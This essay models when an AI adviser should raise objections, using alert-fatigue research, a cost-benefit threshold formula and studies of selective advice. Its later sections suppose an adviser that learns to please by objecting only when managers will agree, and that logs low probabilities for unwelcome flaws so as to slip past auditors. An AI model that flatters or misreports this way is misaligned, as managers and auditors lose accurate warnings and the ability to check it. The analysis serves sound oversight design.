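The double wedge can therefore show that long exposure weakens a response without showing why. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out. But the doctors who misjudged their seniors' fatigue, and the people in tornado country who barely noticed false alarms, are a warning against relying on interviews alone. Researchers could also change one feature of the adviser at a time for managers who have stopped responding. The three causes predict different results:

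| Change to the adviser | If habituation is the cause | If the cry-wolf effect is the cause | If overload is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of silence, then the old rate | Response recovers, then falls again | Stays low | Stays low once the old rate returns |
| A new format for the same objections | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Correct objections in place of mistaken ones | Stays low | Recovers gradually | Stays low |
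| More time for each objection | Stays low | May recover somewhat | Recovers |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. More time lets managers check more objections, and such checking reduced the cry-wolf effect in the chemical-plant simulation. To improve accuracy without changing the number of objections, researchers would probably have to plant some flawed contracts. They should also plant sound contracts with mistaken objections, to find out whether managers who respond more are becoming easier to mislead.

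Scarcity needs a test of its own, in which the adviser suppresses a random share of its objections before the manager sees them. Accuracy and seriousness then stay the same on average, and only the number changes. Suppose the manager acts on a share *r* of correct objections when all of them appear, and on a share *r′* when only a fraction *k* appear. The manager will stop more flawed contracts with fewer objections only if

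*kr′* > *r*

Since *r′* can't be more than 1, this is possible only if *r* is below *k*. If half of the correct objections are lost at random, a manager who already acts on 60% of them can't gain, but one who acts on 20% would gain if that share rose above 40%. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial fully followed about a fifth of the red alerts, so halving the alerts could conceivably have helped there, but only if the share they followed had more than doubled.

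Researchers could separately test whether believing that objections are scarce makes managers heed them more. They could tell some managers that the adviser is allowed only five objections a month, tell others that it has no limit, and show both groups the same five objections. If the first group heeded them more, the managers would be responding to the belief that the adviser had been selective. A third group could be told that the vendor pays for every mistaken objection, to test whether a financial penalty has any further effect.

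Such experiments would need many people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of alert fatigue, the double wedge estimated the overall effect of advice more accurately than the cheaper design only when there were more than about 5,800 decision-makers and fatigue was the strongest they tried. They see no straightforward alternative for estimating the habituation effect itself without extra assumptions. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that people don't influence one another. Researchers could freeze the version of an AI adviser during a trial, but they would find it harder to stop managers from telling a new colleague to ignore it. They might therefore have to assign whole offices, instead of individual managers, to each schedule.

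## When an AI adviser should object

An adviser should object when the expected benefit of doing so is greater than the expected harm. Both depend on five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the decision has a serious flaw
- *r*, the chance that an objection to a flawed decision will change it
- *L*, the loss that changing it would avoid
- *c*, the attention that any objection takes up, right or wrong
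- *k*, the later harm from the credibility that a wrong objection loses

An objection avoids a loss only if the decision is flawed and the principal changes it, so its expected benefit is *prL*. It always costs *c*, and it costs a further *k* if it is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. The adviser should therefore object when

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*k*

which is the same as

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*rL* + *k*)

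OpenAI's rule for comments on code has the same form but no separate term for the chance that the developer acts on a correct comment.

Let the attention that one objection takes be the unit of cost, so that *c* is 1. If the purchasing manager needs ten minutes to consider an objection, a loss of 100 is worth about 17 hours of work. Suppose the manager acts on half of correct objections. If wrong objections did no harm to the adviser's credibility, the threshold would be 1/50, or 2%. If each one did harm worth 4, it would be 5/54, or 9.3%. The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes:

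| Loss avoided (*L*) | Threshold if *k* = 0 | Threshold if *k* = 4 | Threshold if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 56% | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If the loss is below 2, the adviser should keep quiet even when it is certain. The rule leaves out the harm done when a manager acts on a mistaken objection. If needless changes are expensive, *k* should include their expected cost too.

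### Where the credibility cost comes from

A wrong objection does later harm by making the principal less likely to act on correct ones. Suppose the adviser will make *N* more correct objections, each of which could avoid a loss of *L*, and one mistake lowers *r* by *d* for all of them. Then

*k* = *NdL*

If the manager's adviser still has 45 correct objections to make and *L* is 100, a *k* of 4 means that one mistake lowers *r* by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If it lowered *r* by a full point, *k* would be 45 and the threshold would rise from 9.3% to 48%. Any threshold that relies on this unmeasured drop is partly a guess.

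The drop may also fade, though the results in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) suggest that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. Participants judged AI agents from histories of a simulated week, and one thought an agent would have to behave well for a long time to make up for a single wrong action. That would keep *k* high, but people may react differently to reading about a week with an agent than to living through one.

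The formula for *k* implies that an adviser the company will replace next week should object more freely, because it has little credibility left to protect. It also implies that high stakes lower the threshold only if they are unusual. If every future decision put 10,000 at risk instead of 100, each mistake would also do 100 times as much later harm. With *k* at 400, the threshold would be about 7%, not the 0.1% in the table. An adviser at a nuclear plant, where every decision matters, would therefore still have to account for the harm done by false alarms.

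Correct objections, like wrong ones, could lower *r* through habituation and overload, and *c* should include that harm. A lower *r* raises the threshold. If the manager came to act on only 10% of correct objections, the threshold for a loss of 100 would rise from 9.3% to 36%. Objecting less might win back the manager's attention, but it won't help if the manager is ignoring the adviser for some other reason.

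In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model this feedback. Their simulated person always gets familiar decisions right and gets unfamiliar ones right 30% of the time. The AI is never wrong, but each piece of advice the person didn't need reduces by 30% the chance that they follow the next one. Advice that corrects a mistake raises that chance again. Over 100 decisions, the person was right 77% of the time without advice, 85% with constant advice, and 91% when the AI took account of the person's likely attention and gave no advice on familiar decisions.

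The advantage depended on the person being able to make familiar decisions without help. When the simulated person got only 80% of those right, the best policy was to advise every time. Steyvers and Mayer had no data from real people, so their result shows what would follow if redundant advice wore out attention in this way.

### Tests of selective advice

The idea of a threshold based on harms and benefits is old. Horvitz applied it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar. If it was lower, LookOut asked the user first, and if it was lower still, LookOut did nothing. The threshold for acting was the probability at which acting and not acting had the same expected value for the user.

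*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online workers. The workers estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their release before trial. They made their own estimate first, and some then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. One group saw the algorithm's estimate only when a trained model predicted that it was likely to be better than the worker's.

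| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs | Accuracy score | Violators they rated low-risk | Non-violators they rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
| Every time | 31% | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
| At random, roughly a third of the time | 68% | 0.755 | 44% | 39% |
| When the model expected it to help (37% of the time) | 74% | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |

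Showing the advice in a random third of cases more than doubled the rate at which people adopted it when they saw it, from 31% to 68%, but it didn't improve their decisions. On one measure of accuracy they scored slightly lower than people who always saw the advice, and on another the two groups tied. That's because they saw less advice, so they adopted it in only about 23 cases out of 100, compared with 31 when it always appeared. Selective advice helped only when a model chose the right moments for it.

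Within the random group, people who happened to see less advice were more likely to adopt it, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". Chance determined how much advice they saw, so this is fairly good evidence that rarity itself strengthens the response, although the correlation was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen suspect that people habituate to frequent advice or believe rare advice is worth more, but they didn't test either explanation. Rarity may explain less of the gap between the random group and those who always saw the advice. People who always saw it learned to make estimates similar to the advice, so their remaining disagreements with it may have been the ones they felt surest about.

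Later work suggests that a single threshold for objecting may not suit everyone. When Wolczynski and colleagues had an AI withhold some of its financial advice, self-rated experts accepted more of the advice it still gave, while other people tended to accept less. Exploratory evidence also suggested that the self-rated experts made more accurate decisions. An adviser tuned to these results would object least to the most confident managers, which would be a bad policy when their confidence is misplaced.

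A formula can also do worse than a fixed cut-off if its inputs are poor. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an assistant that offers help only when the user is likely enough to accept it, with the threshold set by weighing the harm of needless offers against the harm of missed ones. In a test on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life, about 23% of its offers were needless, compared with about half for older models such as GPT-4o. But when Fu and colleagues tried the thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed cut-off of 50% worked better than the calculated ones, because the estimates of users' needs weren't calibrated (with calibrated estimates, things given a 20% chance, for example, happen 20% of the time). The AI that joined group discussions about a faculty job also used a fixed cut-off, at 70 points out of 100.

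Under the rule above, an adviser that estimates 5% when it should estimate 15% will stay silent about flaws well over the 9.3% threshold. Before using the rule, a company should check the adviser's probabilities against past contracts with known outcomes.

### Counting recent prompts

Some of the best measurements of how people's response to repeated prompts declines come from HeartSteps, an app that prompted people to walk. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a six-week trial of the app with 44 adults. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, so the researchers could compare people's steps after a prompt with their steps at similar moments without one.

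At the start of the trial, a prompt raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 66%. The effect then shrank, and its average over the whole trial, 14%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk raised steps by 107% at first and by 24% on average. A suggestion to walk can't be false the way an alarm can, so the cry-wolf effect is an unlikely cause of the decline. Habituation could explain it, but so could fading enthusiasm for a new app. Walking also takes more effort than reading an objection, so an adviser's influence might fade more slowly.

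*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for the next version that keeps a running count of recent prompts. At each of the five daily decision times, it multiplies the old count by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision time. If the app sends nothing for about three days, the count halves. The algorithm tends to send a prompt when the estimated gain in steps over the next half hour exceeds the estimated later loss, which it calculates from the count.

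An AI adviser could do the same by letting *c* rise with the number of recent objections. If *c* went from 1 to 5 in a busy week, the threshold would rise from 9.3% to 17% for a loss of 100, but only from 1.0% to 1.8% for a loss of 1,000. The adviser would put off reporting minor flaws but still report nearly all the serious ones.

There is still little evidence on how well such restraint works. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 7,711 Fitbit users. Compared with no prompts, an algorithm that chose the content and timing of each prompt added 296 steps a day in the first month and 210 in the second. By the second month, it had no statistically significant advantage over prompts chosen at random. Everyone who got prompts got one every day, so the trial didn't test whether sending fewer would have been better.

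Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that the third version of HeartSteps will switch to improving people's feelings about exercise, because those feelings predict lasting habits better than short bursts of walking do. The designers of an AI adviser face a similar choice between getting the manager to accept today's objection and keeping the manager willing to consider objections next year.

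### What each design risks

A threshold decides which objections the manager sees, but designers can also change how and when they appear. Each option protects the manager's attention at some risk:

| Design | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels | Attention to serious flaws | The adviser marks too much as serious, or a grave flaw as minor |
| A limit on objections | The manager's time | Silence about a flaw that turns up after the limit |
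| Batching | Uninterrupted work | The manager signs before the batch arrives |
| Advice on request | The manager's control | A manager who is confidently wrong never asks |
| Silent logging | Nearly all attention | Nobody reads the log until after the loss |
| Required written replies | Careful thought about each objection | Resentment and stock answers |

Severity levels have the best record, since they helped with drug alerts and the Kenyan clinics' AI uses them. The rule can help set the thresholds between levels. Suppose that requiring a written reply raises the cost of an objection from 1 to 10 and the chance that the manager acts on a correct one from 50% to 80%. The extra benefit, 0.3*pL*, exceeds the extra cost of 9 when *pL* is above 30. The adviser should then require a reply if it is more than 30% sure of a flaw that could lose 100, or more than 3% sure of one that could lose 1,000.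 Below that threshold, an ordinary objection is better.

Control rooms limit alarms because an operator can handle only so many, and a manager's time is limited too. But an adviser that stops after five objections a month will say nothing about a sixth flaw, however serious. Raising *c* as objections accumulate during the month works better, because it would reduce their number in much the same way while still letting the adviser warn of a disaster on the thirtieth.

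Batching objections suits decisions that can wait. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, deferring help could lead a user to accept assistance they would otherwise have declined. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes an AI that helped people play a game. Four of the ten players disliked its unrequested interruptions, though they seldom objected to what it said. One complained that it commented on every change before he had finished making changes. An adviser can avoid this by waiting until the manager has finished a draft, but it should object before the manager promises anything to the supplier.

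Some of those players liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. Advice on request fails people who don't know they need it, but Horvitz described a compromise in LookOut. In its manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked its icon, but users could choose to have a red check mark appear on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. Hovering over the icon then brought up a summary. With a similar mark, a manager could see that the adviser had found something without having to read it immediately. People could habituate to the mark too, so it seems better for moderate flaws than for grave ones.

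Objections can also be shorter. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor 24 changing readings from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. A voice assistant gave alerts but didn't have time to describe every problem. For half the participants, it announced problems in full, in the order they arose. For the rest, it took account of what the participant had learned from a briefing, so it might say "battery low" without naming the drone if the participant expected that drone's battery to fail.

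People caught 85.8% of problems with the second assistant and 78.5% with the first. The benefit came almost entirely from scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. The second assistant said less about what people already knew, so it had time to mention 94% of the problems missing from the briefings, while the first mentioned 38%. People found the right reading after 95% of the shortened alerts and 98% of the full ones. They rated the second assistant as helpful throughout the session, but their ratings of the first fell.

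The better assistant gave more alerts, 49 across the 20 scenes compared with 40, so its advantage didn't come from speaking less often. The two assistants differed in which problems they mentioned, when they did so and how briefly, and Das and colleagues can't say which of these differences mattered. The researchers also controlled what participants had been told in advance, whereas a purchasing adviser would have to guess what the manager knows. If it leaves out a reason the manager needed, the manager may dismiss a correct objection.

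### What AI developers ask of their models

Language model developers give their models written guidance on raising concerns. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should act as a conscientious professional would, including by pointing out when a plan seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision. The constitution also lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious AI. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly instructed models to note briefly and respectfully when a conversation seemed to be going against the user's long-term goals, and then to accept the user's choice. They also discouraged flattery and excessive hedging.

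This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't specify how likely or how serious a problem must be before the model mentions it. That would be hard for one document to do when it covers subjects as different as poetry and surgery, so a company that installs an adviser has to estimate *L* for its own decisions. Respecting the final decision also implies not repeating an objection that the principal has considered and rejected. This fits the evidence from prescribing software, where repeating a rejected alert almost never worked.

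### Warnings that the rule would hold back

A high threshold will sometimes suppress a warning that mattered. Suppose the manager's adviser has 200 suspicions in a year, each with a 5% chance of being right and a possible loss of 100. With a threshold of 9.3%, the adviser mentions none of them. Sending them all would avoid expected losses of 500 but use up attention and credibility worth 960, so silence is the better policy on average. But about ten flawed contracts that the adviser had suspected would go through, which would be hard to explain to the manager afterwards.

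The calculation also assumes that the adviser knows the stakes. If one of those ten flaws could lose 10,000 instead of 100, silence would give up expected benefits of 5,450 to save 960. Selective advice had a similar drawback in Noti and Chen's experiment. Workers who saw advice only when a model predicted it would help were more accurate overall than those who always saw it, but they rated more of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low-risk (51%, compared with 42%). The model was trained to improve overall accuracy, and its training did not penalize missed dangers more than false accusations.

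Setting thresholds by the stakes is a good reply as long as the adviser uses the average loss, not the most likely one. If a flaw has a 95% chance of causing a loss of 100 and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the average loss is 595, and the threshold falls from 9.3% to 1.7%. The adviser would then report all 200 suspicions.

This reply has a weakness, because a fluent language model can come up with a possible catastrophe for almost any contract. If it gave every contract a small chance of ruin, it would object to all of them, and the manager would soon stop reading its objections. People other than the adviser should therefore set the stakes for each type of decision in advance. For example, the company could count anything involving safety, fraud or unlimited liability as a loss of 10,000. This would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list, so the adviser would also need some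 freedom to raise the stakes itself, perhaps in a separate format that someone reviews for overuse.

### Advisers that learn to please

An adviser that wants to stay credible may learn to object only when the manager is likely to agree. Following the rule has a similar effect, because the threshold for objecting rises as *r* falls. With a stubborn manager who acts on only 5% of correct objections, the adviser would have to be 56% sure of a flaw that could lose 100 before objecting. Stubborn managers, who most need opposition, would therefore hear the fewest objections and might take the silence for approval.

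Fu and colleagues use a threshold that goes further in this direction. If a user certainly needs help, and a needless offer is as bad as a missed one, the assistant speaks only when the user is at least 50% likely to accept. It would therefore withhold a correct warning that the user was 40% likely to accept. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless offer, the threshold drops to 9%. High stakes therefore reduce the problem, but a correct warning that the user would reject still counts as a kind of false alarm.

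Asking people whether they trust an AI adviser is unlikely to reveal that its objections have lost their force. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the AI as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than human advisers, but none of this changed how much they gave. People can evidently trust an adviser while noticing that it flatters them, and high ratings don't mean that it affects their decisions.

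One remedy is to fix *r* for each type of decision, so that a stubborn manager gets the same objections as an open-minded one. The drawback is that some of these objections will have a higher cost than expected benefit. If the adviser is 20% sure of a flaw that could lose 100, objecting to the stubborn manager has an expected benefit of 1 and a cost of 4.2. But that benefit includes only the chance of changing the manager's mind. The objection may also be useful to a colleague, a board or a successor who reads the file, and if the possible loss were 10,000, it would be worth making even for the stubborn manager alone. Developers should also avoid using the manager's acceptance as the adviser's reward in training. They could instead score the adviser on whether the flaws turned out to be real, although it may take years to find out.

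### Auditing what the adviser withheld

Outside auditors could check whether an adviser is holding back too much if it logs each suspicion with its estimates of *p* and *L*. But a random check would often miss the problem. Of the 936 contracts that the adviser with 70% precision lets through, five are seriously flawed. An auditor who reads 100 of the 936 at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the five. Auditors would do better to start with the suspicions just below the threshold and the contracts with the most at stake.

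Auditors also need to know how managers would have responded to the withheld objections, and HeartSteps offers a method. Liao and colleagues kept the chance of sending a prompt between 10% and 80%, so researchers could later estimate the effects of both prompts and silence. An adviser could likewise send a random tenth of the objections that fall just short of its threshold. If many of them led to worthwhile changes, the threshold would be too high. The adviser shouldn't copy the 80% cap, which kept the app silent at least a fifth of the time, because withholding a serious warning at random could do far more harm than skipping a suggestion to walk.

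The adviser has to write the log, which limits what an audit can find. The log will omit any flaw the adviser didn't notice, and an adviser that has learned to please may record a low probability for whatever the manager doesn't want to hear. So auditors would have to read some contracts without seeing the adviser's estimates. An AI auditor of the same make may well miss the same flaws.
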